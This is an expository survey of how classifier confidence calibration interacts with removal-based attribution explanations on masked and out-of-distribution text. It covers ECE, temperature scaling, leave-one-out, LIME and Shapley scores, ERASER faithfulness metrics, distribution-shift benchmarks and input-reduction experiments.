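# Model Confidence and Attribution Explanations on Altered and Out-of-Distribution Inputs

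## Confidence, calibration, attribution and the removal of words

An attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring the importance of each input feature, such as each word in a film review. Developers use attributions to check that a model relies on sensible evidence, and people can use them to dispute automated decisions they have received. Most attribution methods remove a word, run the model again, and record how far its confidence falls. Researchers usually test the finished explanations by removing words too. Both practices depend on the model's output for texts with missing words, and such texts are often unlike anything in the training data.

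### Confidence and calibration

A classifier picks one label from a fixed set. For each label it computes a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

A classifier predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For example, if a sentiment classifier's logits for a review are 2.2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the probability of "positive" is $e^{2.2}/(e^{2.2}+1)$, or about 0.90, so the model predicts "positive" with a confidence of about 0.90.

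Nothing in the softmax makes 0.90 a true probability of being right. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level $p$, where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $\hat{P}$ the confidence and $Y$ the true label:

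$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

Two predictions rarely have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins of similar confidence, typically 10 to 20 bins. A calibration error is a number for the gap between confidence and accuracy over a whole set of inputs, and the usual one is the expected calibration error (ECE). It averages the gap over the bins $B_m$, weighting each bin by its share of the $n$ predictions:

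$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, grouped into two bins by confidence. The first bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.92, and 48 are right, an accuracy of 0.80. The second has 40 with an average confidence of 0.62, and 26 are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE weights each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the predictions, which gives 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.084. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that without the weights, a nearly empty bin would count as much as a full one.

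ECE has known faults, some of them important for texts with missing words. If 60% of examples belong to one class, a classifier that ignores its input and always assigns that class a probability of 60% gets a perfect score (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). Binning can also hide errors, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel (*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, 2026). *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the binned estimate as biased upward, and for a fixed model the estimate shrinks as the test set grows. An ECE from 500 masked reviews is therefore not directly comparable to one from 50,000 whole reviews.

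Another measure uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, introduced it as a calibration error:

$$\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{KL}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_{Y \mid f(X)} \,\|\, f(X)\bigr)\bigr], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c \,\|\, q) = \sum_k c_k \log \frac{c_k}{q_k}$$

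Here $f(X)$ is the model's vector of probabilities, and $P_{Y \mid f(X)}$ gives the actual label frequencies among all inputs that receive that vector. The measure ranges from zero to infinity and gives more weight to errors near certainty. With two labels, a confidence of 0.90 and an actual frequency of 0.80 give a value of 0.044. A confidence of 0.99 and an actual frequency of 0.89 give 0.169, nearly four times as much. ECE would be the same in both cases because the gap is 0.10 in each.

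Berta and colleagues describe the KL error as how much the best possible recalibration of a model's outputs would reduce its cross-entropy. Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimize in training, is the average of $-\log$ of the probability the model gave to the true label. Nobody observes the true frequencies, so every calibration error is an estimate that depends on some choice of bins, smoothing or recalibrator.

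The simplest recalibration is temperature scaling: divide every logit by one number $T$ before the softmax.

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities toward each other. With $T = 2$, the review that scored 0.90 now scores 0.75. The order of the logits stays the same, so the predicted label does too. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. Researchers choose $T$ by minimizing cross-entropy on held-out labeled examples. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%, and of a sentiment classifier from 6.6% to 1.8%. They assumed that the held-out examples and the later test inputs come from the same distribution, so a temperature fitted on whole reviews is not guaranteed to improve calibration on reviews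 with words missing.

### Attribution

The most direct attribution method is leave-one-out. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposed erasing parts of the input, or of a network's internal representation, and measuring the harm. For single words, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the importance of word $x_i$ in the text $x$ as

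$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

where $y$ is the label the model predicted for the whole text and $x_{-i}$ is the text without the word. The label $y$ stays fixed. If the removal flips the prediction to "negative", the formula still uses the probability of "positive".

An invented example will make this concrete. The review is "dull plot but superb acting", and the made-up classifier gives "positive" 0.90.

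| Word removed | Altered input | Probability of "positive" | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | plot but superb acting | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| plot | dull but superb acting | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| but | dull plot superb acting | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| superb | dull plot but acting | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| acting | dull plot but superb | 0.87 | 0.03 |

Each text in the second column is an altered input, which papers often call a counterfactual input. The model's output on it is a counterfactual prediction. "Superb" gets nearly all the credit, "but" gets a little, and "dull" has a negative score because removing it makes the model more confident.

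Any error in the confidence carries over to these scores. At a temperature of 2, this classifier's 0.90 becomes 0.75 and its 0.25 becomes 0.37, so the score for "superb" drops from 0.65 to 0.38, even though no predicted label changes. With two labels and one temperature, the ranking of the words also stays the same, but a temperature that varied with the number of missing words could change the ranking of larger removals.

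Four other methods come up throughout this literature:

- Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as a word's embedding (the vector of numbers that represents the word inside the network) changes slightly. Feng and colleagues multiply the gradient by the embedding to approximate leave-one-out in a single pass forward and back, where leave-one-out itself needs one extra run per word.
- Integrated gradients adds up such gradients along a path from an uninformative baseline, such as a row of placeholder tokens, to the real input.
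- LIME runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting probabilities. The weights of the linear model are the attribution.
- The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. It is a word's average contribution when the words join the input one at a time, taken over every possible order.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 published methods, including LIME and several based on Shapley values, differ in only three choices: how to remove features, which model output to examine, and how to summarize the results. A summary is necessary because the number of possible altered inputs grows quickly, from 32 subsets for five words to more than a million for twenty. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*,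 point out that LIME and Shapley scores are both weighted sums of the model's predictions on those subsets. Most of the subsets lack several words, so most of the predictions in the sum are for fragments of the text.

How would anyone know whether an attribution is any good? DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, separate two standards. A plausible explanation is one that people find agreeable. A faithful one picks out the words that the model in fact relied on, and faithfulness, more broadly, is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behavior. For faithfulness they proposed two measures that have become standard. Let $r$ be the set of words that the explanation marks as important:

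$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x \text{ without } r)$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid r \text{ alone})$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence after removing the important words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those words, so lower is better, which confuses many readers because the name suggests the opposite. Suppose the explanation in the example marks "but" and "superb" as the top two words. If the model's confidence is 0.08 on the remaining text, "dull plot acting", comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82. If its confidence is 0.84 on "but superb" alone, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. Both values look excellent, but they would even if 0.08 and 0.84 were accidents of how the network handles broken phrases.

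Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident about the fragment than about the whole text. DeYoung and colleagues recorded this for several combinations of dataset and method, including an average of −0.079 for LIME on a reading-comprehension dataset. On film reviews, they also found that a more plausible method can be less faithful. Scores from attention (the weights a network places on words as it processes a text) agreed better with human highlights than LIME did, 0.417 against 0.280, but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129. Random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.058. Researchers usually average the measures over several cutoffs, such as the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, because a single cutoff is arbitrary.

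### Ways to remove a word

Most models need a complete input, so removing a word can mean several things. A removal method is a rule for what to do instead of deleting the word. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five removal methods for text. They would remove the word "superb" as follows:

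- Dropping the word shortens the text to "dull plot but acting" and leaves no trace of a gap.
- A mask token is a special placeholder that takes the word's position, so the gap stays visible.
- A zero vector replaces the word's embedding with zeros. The position remains, with nothing in it that resembles a word.
- An attention mask leaves the word in the sequence but blocks every other position from drawing on it.
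- A plausible fill-in uses a language model to propose words for the gap. The classifier runs on each completed text, and the average of its outputs, weighted by how likely each proposal is, serves as the prediction.

The choice of how to remove a word can greatly change the explanation. Suppose a language model proposes "great" for the gap with probability 0.5, "solid" with 0.25 and "wooden" with 0.25, and the classifier gives the three completed reviews 0.92, 0.84 and 0.08. The weighted average is 0.69. The score for "superb" is then 0.21, whereas dropping the word gave 0.65 for the same model and review. If the context makes the missing word nearly certain, the language model puts it back, and its importance comes out close to zero.

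An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the model was trained on. Hase and colleagues give a clear example of how removing words produces such inputs. A classifier learns to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and its predictions are then explained by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation compares the real prediction with the model's output for a lone mask token. No training example had any bearing on that output, which depends on the network's random starting values and other accidents of its training. Longer texts reduce the problem because some real words remain, but they don't eliminate it.

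### What should the confidence be when words are missing?

The literature holds three different answers, and papers do not always say which one they have in mind.

One answer is the true frequency of the label given what remains. Collect every review of the form "dull plot but ___ acting", count how many are positive, and the model's confidence should match. Covert and colleagues defend a version of this. They argue that only one removal method agrees with the axioms of probability, namely averaging the model's predictions over the missing features in proportion to how likely those features are, given the ones that remain:

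$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

Here $x_S$ is the part of the input that remains. If the model's probabilities on whole texts are the true ones, this average equals the true frequency. The plausible fill-in is an attempt to approximate this average. Decker and colleagues propose a related requirement, that the model be calibrated under every subset of features that the explanation uses.

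A model that matches the true frequency of positive reviews for each particular remainder is calibrated, but a model can be calibrated without matching those frequencies. For example, a model that gave 0.5 to every altered input would be perfectly calibrated on a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. It would be useless for attribution, since every removal would have the same effect.

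Another answer is no confidence at all. Feng and colleagues shortened inputs by repeatedly deleting the least important word, a procedure they call input reduction, and ended with fragments that people could not make sense of. They hold that a model should not make any prediction on such fragments. To push it that way they trained for high entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, on the reduced texts $\tilde{x}$ alongside ordinary accuracy on the regular ones. The objective to maximize is

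$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} \mathbb{H}\bigl(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\bigr)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. With two labels, entropy is highest at 0.5 each.

The remaining answer is that the model should repeat its original prediction. Covert and colleagues list two methods that build this in, L2X and REAL-X, which look for features that on their own lead to nearly the same output as the full input. Aiming for low sufficiency also means wanting the model to repeat its prediction from the words an explanation keeps. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* describes a proposal by Tao and colleagues to compare confidence with stability, so that a model that is 90% confident should give the same label to 90% of slightly altered copies of the input. Repeating the prediction makes sense for small changes, but it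 can't work as a general rule for removals. Removing "superb" from "dull plot but superb acting" leaves the same four words as removing "wooden" from "dull plot but wooden acting", and the model can't repeat two opposite predictions with one output.

In the running example, suppose 70% of reviews of the form "dull plot but ___ acting" are positive, because a complaint and then "but" is usually followed by praise.

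| Standard for "dull plot but acting" | Probability of "positive" | Resulting score for "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| True frequency given the remaining words | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| No confidence | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Original prediction | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| What the invented model does | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Of the three, the true frequency has the strongest claim to be a general standard. It stays close to the original prediction when a word that hardly matters is removed, and falls back to the overall share of positive reviews when every word is removed. In a balanced dataset that share is 0.5, the same as no confidence. In an unbalanced dataset the two standards differ. If 80% of all reviews are positive, a review with no words left should get 0.8 by frequency and 0.5 by the no-confidence rule.

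The harder disagreement is over fragments that look meaningless to people but predict the label. If nine in ten reviews containing the word "acting" were positive, a confidence of 0.9 on that single word would be correct by frequency, but under Feng and colleagues' rule it should still be 0.5. Which standard is better depends on whether the aim is to forecast labels well within the dataset or to build a model that responds to text as people do. The frequency standard is also hard to apply, because hardly any fragment occurs often enough to estimate a frequency. Researchers therefore check calibration over large groups of altered inputs, giving each input the label of the text it came from.

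### Two separate questions

The invented model's 0.25 raises two questions that papers on explanation often run together.

One question is whether confidence is calibrated on altered inputs. A single review can't answer it, because calibration is a property of groups of predictions. But if the model gave "positive" a probability of about 0.25 on thousands of such fragments, and 70% of the original reviews were positive, its confidence would be badly off. The model might shift toward "negative" whenever a word is missing, regardless of which word it is. A systematic shift toward certain classes when parts of the input are missing is called missingness bias.

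The other question is whether attributions match the model's counterfactual predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct. This agreement is called consistency, and it is one way to test faithfulness. Leave-one-out is consistent by construction for single words, because its scores are differences between predictions, but consistency isn't guaranteed for larger removals. The scores of "but" and "superb" add up to 0.12 + 0.65 = 0.77, while removing both words lowers the prediction by 0.82. A linear explanation such as LIME's implies that effects add up in this way, so a gap of that size would count against it.

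Good calibration and accurate attribution do not guarantee each other. The score of 0.65 for "superb" exactly describes how this model's output changes when the word is removed, even though the resulting output of 0.25 is far from the 70% of such reviews that are positive. A well-calibrated model can also have a gradient attribution that badly mispredicts its output after a word is removed, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes around the full text and removing a word is a large change.

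## How calibration holds up under distribution shift

Most of what researchers know about confidence outside the training data comes from benchmarks of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. Researchers train a classifier on one dataset, run it on another labeled dataset, such as blurred photographs or questions from a different website, and compare its confidence with its accuracy there. Hardly any of these benchmarks remove words. But if confidence doesn't match accuracy even on complete questions from a new source, there is little reason to trust it on sentences with missing words without checking.

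### The benchmarks of 2017 to 2020

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two labels. In 2017 Guo and colleagues tested much larger networks and found that they tended to be overconfident, with an ECE typically between 4% and 10% on ordinary test data. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a 5-layer network had an ECE of 4.9% and a more accurate 110-layer network had 16.5%. Their explanation is that once a network labels nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower its training loss, the cross-entropy, by raising its confidence, and a large network has the capacity to keep doing so. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the test cross-entropy got worse.

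In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested calibration under shift. They distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand classes) in 16 ways, each at five intensities, and kept the labels. In a third dataset, 37 million online adverts that people either clicked or ignored, they replaced each categorical feature with a random value at a set probability. They compared a plain network with several remedies, including a temperature fitted on unaltered data and a deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of networks that started training from different random values.

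| Test data | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, distorted | 12.7 / 28.8 | 4.9 / 18.0 | 3.7 / 11.0 |
| ImageNet, distorted | 10.2 / 16.4 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 3.2 / 5.3 |
| Adverts, randomized | 9.7 / 13.5 | 11.3 / 14.9 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

Each cell gives the median and 75th percentile of the ECE, in percent, across the altered versions of the test set. Temperature scaling improved calibration on the altered images, but much less than it does on clean ones. Guo and colleagues had used it to get the ECE below 1% for every network they tried on undistorted CIFAR-10. It made calibration worse on the adverts. Ensembles did best on the images, and five networks gave most of the improvement.

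Ovadia and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older kind of text network, on posts from ten newsgroups, then tested it on posts from ten other newsgroups and sentences from an unrelated corpus. None of its ten labels was correct for those texts, so ECE does not apply, and ideally the model would have no confidence in any label. Most methods gave higher-entropy (less confident) predictions on the unrelated sentences. On the unfamiliar newsgroups, only the ensembles did so consistently, and temperature scaling barely raised the entropy.

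By 2020 most text classifiers were pretrained transformers, networks that first learn from a large body of raw text and then from labeled examples of one task. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, trained two of them, BERT and RoBERTa, on three tasks and tested each on a second, less familiar dataset. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same, and which of four continuations of a sentence is most plausible. They also tried label smoothing, which trains the network toward a probability of 0.9 for the right label instead of 1. RoBERTa's ECE, in percent, came out as follows:

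| Task | Test set | Usual training | Usual training, then temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | SNLI (familiar) | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Entailment | MNLI (new) | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Paraphrase | Quora (familiar) | 2.3 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| Paraphrase | Twitter (new) | 9.6 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| Continuation | SWAG (familiar) | 1.8 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| Continuation | HellaSWAG (new) | 11.9 | 11.2 | 2.1 |

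Pretraining clearly improved calibration. On MNLI, RoBERTa had an ECE of 3.6%, while an older network without pretraining had 12.8%. But the temperature fitted on familiar data barely improved calibration on HellaSWAG, whose wrong answers exploit the weaknesses of pretrained models. The best temperature was 1.10 on SWAG and 2.77 on HellaSWAG. For the invented review classifier with logits of 2.2 and 0, those temperatures give confidences of 0.88 and 0.69. Choosing the right temperature requires labels from the new data.

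RoBERTa's average confidence fell sharply under the shift, but not as much as its accuracy, which dropped from 82% on SWAG to 42% on HellaSWAG. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it must have been at least 81% on SWAG and at most 54% on HellaSWAG. Label smoothing closed most of the remaining gap, but made ECE much worse on in-distribution data. I would not read too much into its success on HellaSWAG, since lowering confidence everywhere is bound to improve ECE where accuracy has collapsed.

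### Newer models

The pattern from those years partly holds for newer networks. Shift still tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, and a correction fitted on familiar data can still make calibration worse, but some newer networks are not overconfident before the shift.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image networks with three newer ones with heavier pretraining and regularization (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. On ordinary ImageNet, the newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error, or ECE (9.4% versus 3.8%). Shift improved the newer networks' calibration. On ImageNet-V2, a real-world variant of the test set, their ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while the older networks'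 ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

Shift pushed both groups in the same direction, although the result looks like a reversal. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 86% and an average confidence of 77%, and on shifted data these fall to 75% and 73%. Confidence has risen by 7 points relative to accuracy, and the gap has shrunk from 9 points to 2 only because the network started out underconfident. Recalibration on familiar data removes that initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary ImageNet from 9.4% to 1.6%, but at the two most severe levels of distortion it left EVA's ECE 1.8 and 3.4 points higher than without recalibration.

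*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for satellite-image models. Under the most severe shift, temperature scaling raised ECE for four models by 1.3 to 5.8 points and lowered it for two others by 2.5 and 5.7 points. Ensembles reduced ECE by as much as 18 points.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent study of images. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with shifts that occur in practice, such as a new mammography scanner or a different way of staining tissue. Models that started from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles helped regardless of the recalibration method. Methods designed for shift were not reliably better than simple ones. For single models, adding a few unrelated images (photographs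 of textures) to the recalibration data helped most. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data, as it had with label smoothing in 2020. The texture result is encouraging for attribution, because anyone can produce masked texts in advance and add them to the recalibration data.

The 2026 evidence on language models is thinner and comes mostly from small models. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the probabilities models gave their answers had an ECE of 14% on questions in new languages, and a learned calibrator reduced it to 8%. A variant of that calibrator did well on familiar data but worse than the raw probabilities when transferred between mathematics datasets, much like temperature scaling in the 2019 results. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics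 to give better confidence estimates. Their calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, though clear deviations remained. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) keeps adjusting the model on the new questions without labels, which cut the ECE of four small models by 56% to 78% across four domains.

### Why confidence can grow far from the data

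*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence approaches 1 far from the training data for a broad class of networks, those built from linear layers and ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

1. As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, the network is a chain of linear maps. The input space therefore divides into finitely many convex regions, and in region $l$ the logits are $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$.
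2. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outward along a straight line. A straight line can't leave a convex region and come back, and the number of regions is finite, so the line eventually enters a region $t$ that it never leaves.
3. In that region the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V^t$. Let $k^*$ be the class whose logit rises fastest. Its lead over any other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
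4. The softmax turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1:

$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq k^*} e^{-\left(\alpha \langle v_{k^*} - v_k,\, x \rangle + a_{k^*} - a_k\right)}} \longrightarrow 1$$

The proof assumes that no two rows of $V^l$ are identical, which is true of practically any trained network. It does not cover the rare directions in which two classes tie for the fastest rise.

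Suppose there are two classes and the lead in the final region is $0.5\alpha - 1$. Confidence is 0.73 at $\alpha = 4$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 20$. A temperature of 2 halves the lead, but confidence still reaches 0.9999 at $\alpha = 40$, so no fixed temperature solves the problem. However, Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to the training examples, approach equal probabilities for every class far from the training data.

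They tested the theorem by scaling up images of random noise. A CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence at a median scaling factor of 8.1, and a network for handwritten digits did so at 1.5. Most of these scaled images exceed the maximum pixel value, and the theorem does not directly apply to inputs with such a limit, so the results on valid images matter more here. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test set, 83% on noise and 80% on photographs of house numbers, for which none of its ten labels is correct. Training it to spread its probability evenly on noise lowered its confidence to 10% on noise and 26% on house numbers, but left it at 76% on unfamiliar photographs from CIFAR-100.

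A review with a few words missing is not far from the data in the theorem's sense. The remaining words keep their usual embeddings, and a mask token has an embedding of ordinary size. Replacing an embedding with zeros moves the input toward the origin, whereas the proof moves it away. The theorem also doesn't cover transformers, because attention and layer normalization, which rescales each word's vector to a standard size, are not piecewise linear. Still, as in the networks the theorem covers, nothing in a transformer's softmax lowers confidence because evidence is missing. If deleting "superb" leaves a large gap between the logits, confidence will be high, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

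### Attributions as warning signs

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, used attributions to improve confidence under shift. They trained a RoBERTa model to answer questions by picking a phrase from a passage, using SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia, and then applied it to three other datasets. For each answer, they computed LIME or SHAP scores (SHAP estimates Shapley values) by replacing words with mask tokens, and added up the scores by type of word, such as all proper nouns in the question. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 500 labeled examples from each new dataset to predict whether an answer was right.

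They call the forest a calibrator, but they mainly measured how well it ranks answers. They did not check whether, for example, answers scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. The figures below show average answer quality (word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) as the model answers more questions, starting with the highest-scored.

| New dataset | Model's own confidence | Forest without attributions | Forest with LIME |
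|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adversarial | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

The forest without attributions used the same word types, top model probabilities and text lengths, so the last improvement comes from the attributions. It is large only on SQuAD-Adversarial, where every passage ends with a distractor sentence written to fool the model. A forest trained on that dataset did not help on the other two, though forests did transfer between TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples, which requires access to the model's weights, worked better than the forest on two of the three datasets.

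SHAP did slightly worse than LIME on all three. Ye and Durrett suggest this is because SHAP gives high weight to copies of the input with very few words left, which may not be meaningful examples for question answering. The differences are a point or less, so this explanation is a conjecture, but it points to the problem with heavily masked text.

*CATFOOD* (Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych, 2023) extended the method by adding questions and answers written by larger language models to the training data, trying attention and gradient attributions as well, and giving the forest a numerical summary of the most important words. On SQuAD-Adversarial, the ranking measure rose from 84.3 with SHAP features alone to 88.4 with the best combination. On TriviaQA it rose from 71.8 to 76.4, but the forest's accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 72.0% to 70.7%. Part of the TriviaQA gain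 must come from the extra data making the question-answering model more accurate, since better answers raise the ranking measure even if the ranking stays the same.

Adding SHAP features to the original model's confidence hardly changed calibration, as measured by MacroCE. MacroCE averages two numbers: how far the scores of right answers fall short of 1, and how far the scores of wrong answers lie above 0. A forest that gave every answer the same score would get exactly 0.5. With the SHAP features, MacroCE went from 0.474 to 0.471 on SQuAD-Adversarial and from 0.539 to 0.545 on TriviaQA. Attributions therefore helped sort answers much more than they helped give each one a trustworthy probability.

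These gains also do not show that the attributions were faithful, because a random forest can use any regularity in its inputs, including one that masking creates. Later work has looked for signals inside the model instead. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) predicts correctness from internal features that correspond to identified steps in how the model solves a task, and compares these features with temperature-scaled output probabilities.

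### From shifted datasets to altered inputs

Benchmarks can show how a model's confidence behaves on average under the shifts they test. The results above differ by model, dataset and severity, so they are not a safe basis for predicting calibration error on an untested kind of input. Distorted photographs and HellaSWAG questions are also complete inputs with their own labels, while "dull plot but acting" is a fragment whose label comes from a longer text.

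The advert experiment comes closest to what explanation methods do, because replacing a feature with a random value is a removal method. It is also the experiment in which temperature scaling raised the median ECE. However, ECE is an average over many inputs, while an attribution depends on the model's output for particular inputs. A model that outputs 0.5 for every altered input can therefore have an ECE of zero on a balanced dataset and still be useless for attribution.

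## Experiments that remove the unimportant words

Explanation methods usually delete a word to see whether it matters. In input reduction, Feng and colleagues instead deleted the words that seemed unimportant, one after another, and read what was left. Usually only one or two words remained, and they made no sense. If importance scores measure what they appear to measure, the remaining words should be the ones the prediction depends on.

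### Input reduction

The procedure has three steps:

1. Score every word in the text by its leave-one-out importance. Feng and colleagues used the faster gradient approximation, which picked the same words for removal as running the model once per word.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on the shorter text. If the predicted label is the same, go back to step 1. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

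Always deleting the lowest-scoring word can lead to a dead end, so they added a beam search. It tracks several partly shortened versions at once and considers deleting any of the five lowest-scoring words, or fewer once the text is short. The stopping rule concerns only the label, so confidence can fall. But each step deletes a word whose removal should lower confidence only slightly, which tends to keep it high.

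They ran this on three tasks. Each input has two parts, and they shortened only one of them.

| Dataset | Task | Part shortened | Part left whole | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Find the answer in a paragraph | Question | Paragraph | DrQA |
| SNLI | Decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither | Hypothesis | Premise | BiMPM |
| VQA | Answer a question about an image | Question | Image | Show, Ask, Attend and Answer |

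All three models process text with LSTMs, an older kind of network. On average, 1.5 words of the hypothesis remained on SNLI, and about 2.3 words of the question remained on SQuAD and VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. Results were similar for sentiment analysis and quiz questions, where the input is a single text.

In one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV gives Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on experiments in Colorado Springs. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answers correctly with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cuts the question to "did", and the model gives the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. As an explanation of the prediction, "did" would have a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, a better score than the complete question would get.

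In another example, the paragraph names the teams' practice sites before the Super Bowl, San Jose State for the Panthers and Stanford University for the Broncos. The model gives one probability for where the answer starts and another for where it ends.

| Question | Confidence (start / end) | Next word deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 / 0.89 | Broncos |
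| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 / 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 / 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 / 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 / 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 / 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 / 0.50 | |

The first deletion removes "Broncos", so a reader can no longer tell which team the question is about and would have to split the probability between two places. The model still answers "Stanford University" with a confidence of about 0.9.

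The attribution is correct here. "Broncos" gets the lowest score in the original question because the model does not use the word, and a developer would benefit from knowing that. Leave-one-out is less helpful when the problem appears only after several deletions, because every score on the full question can look sensible even though the model will answer from a fragment that no one would accept.

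### How people read the reduced inputs

To test whether the fragments were as meaningless as they looked, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. One group of crowd workers did the task with the original inputs and another with the reduced ones. On SQuAD, the workers' word-overlap score was 80.58 with the original questions and 31.72 with the reduced ones. On VQA, their accuracy was 76.11% with the original questions and 40.60% with the reduced ones.

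The SNLI results are less clear-cut. With reduced hypotheses, people's accuracy fell from 76.40% to 27.66% on entailments, but only from 76.20% to 60.60% on contradictions and from 55.40% to 52.66% on neutral pairs. Their average over the three labels was 47%, compared with 33% for guessing, so they could still get some information from the premise and a hypothesis of about a word and a half.

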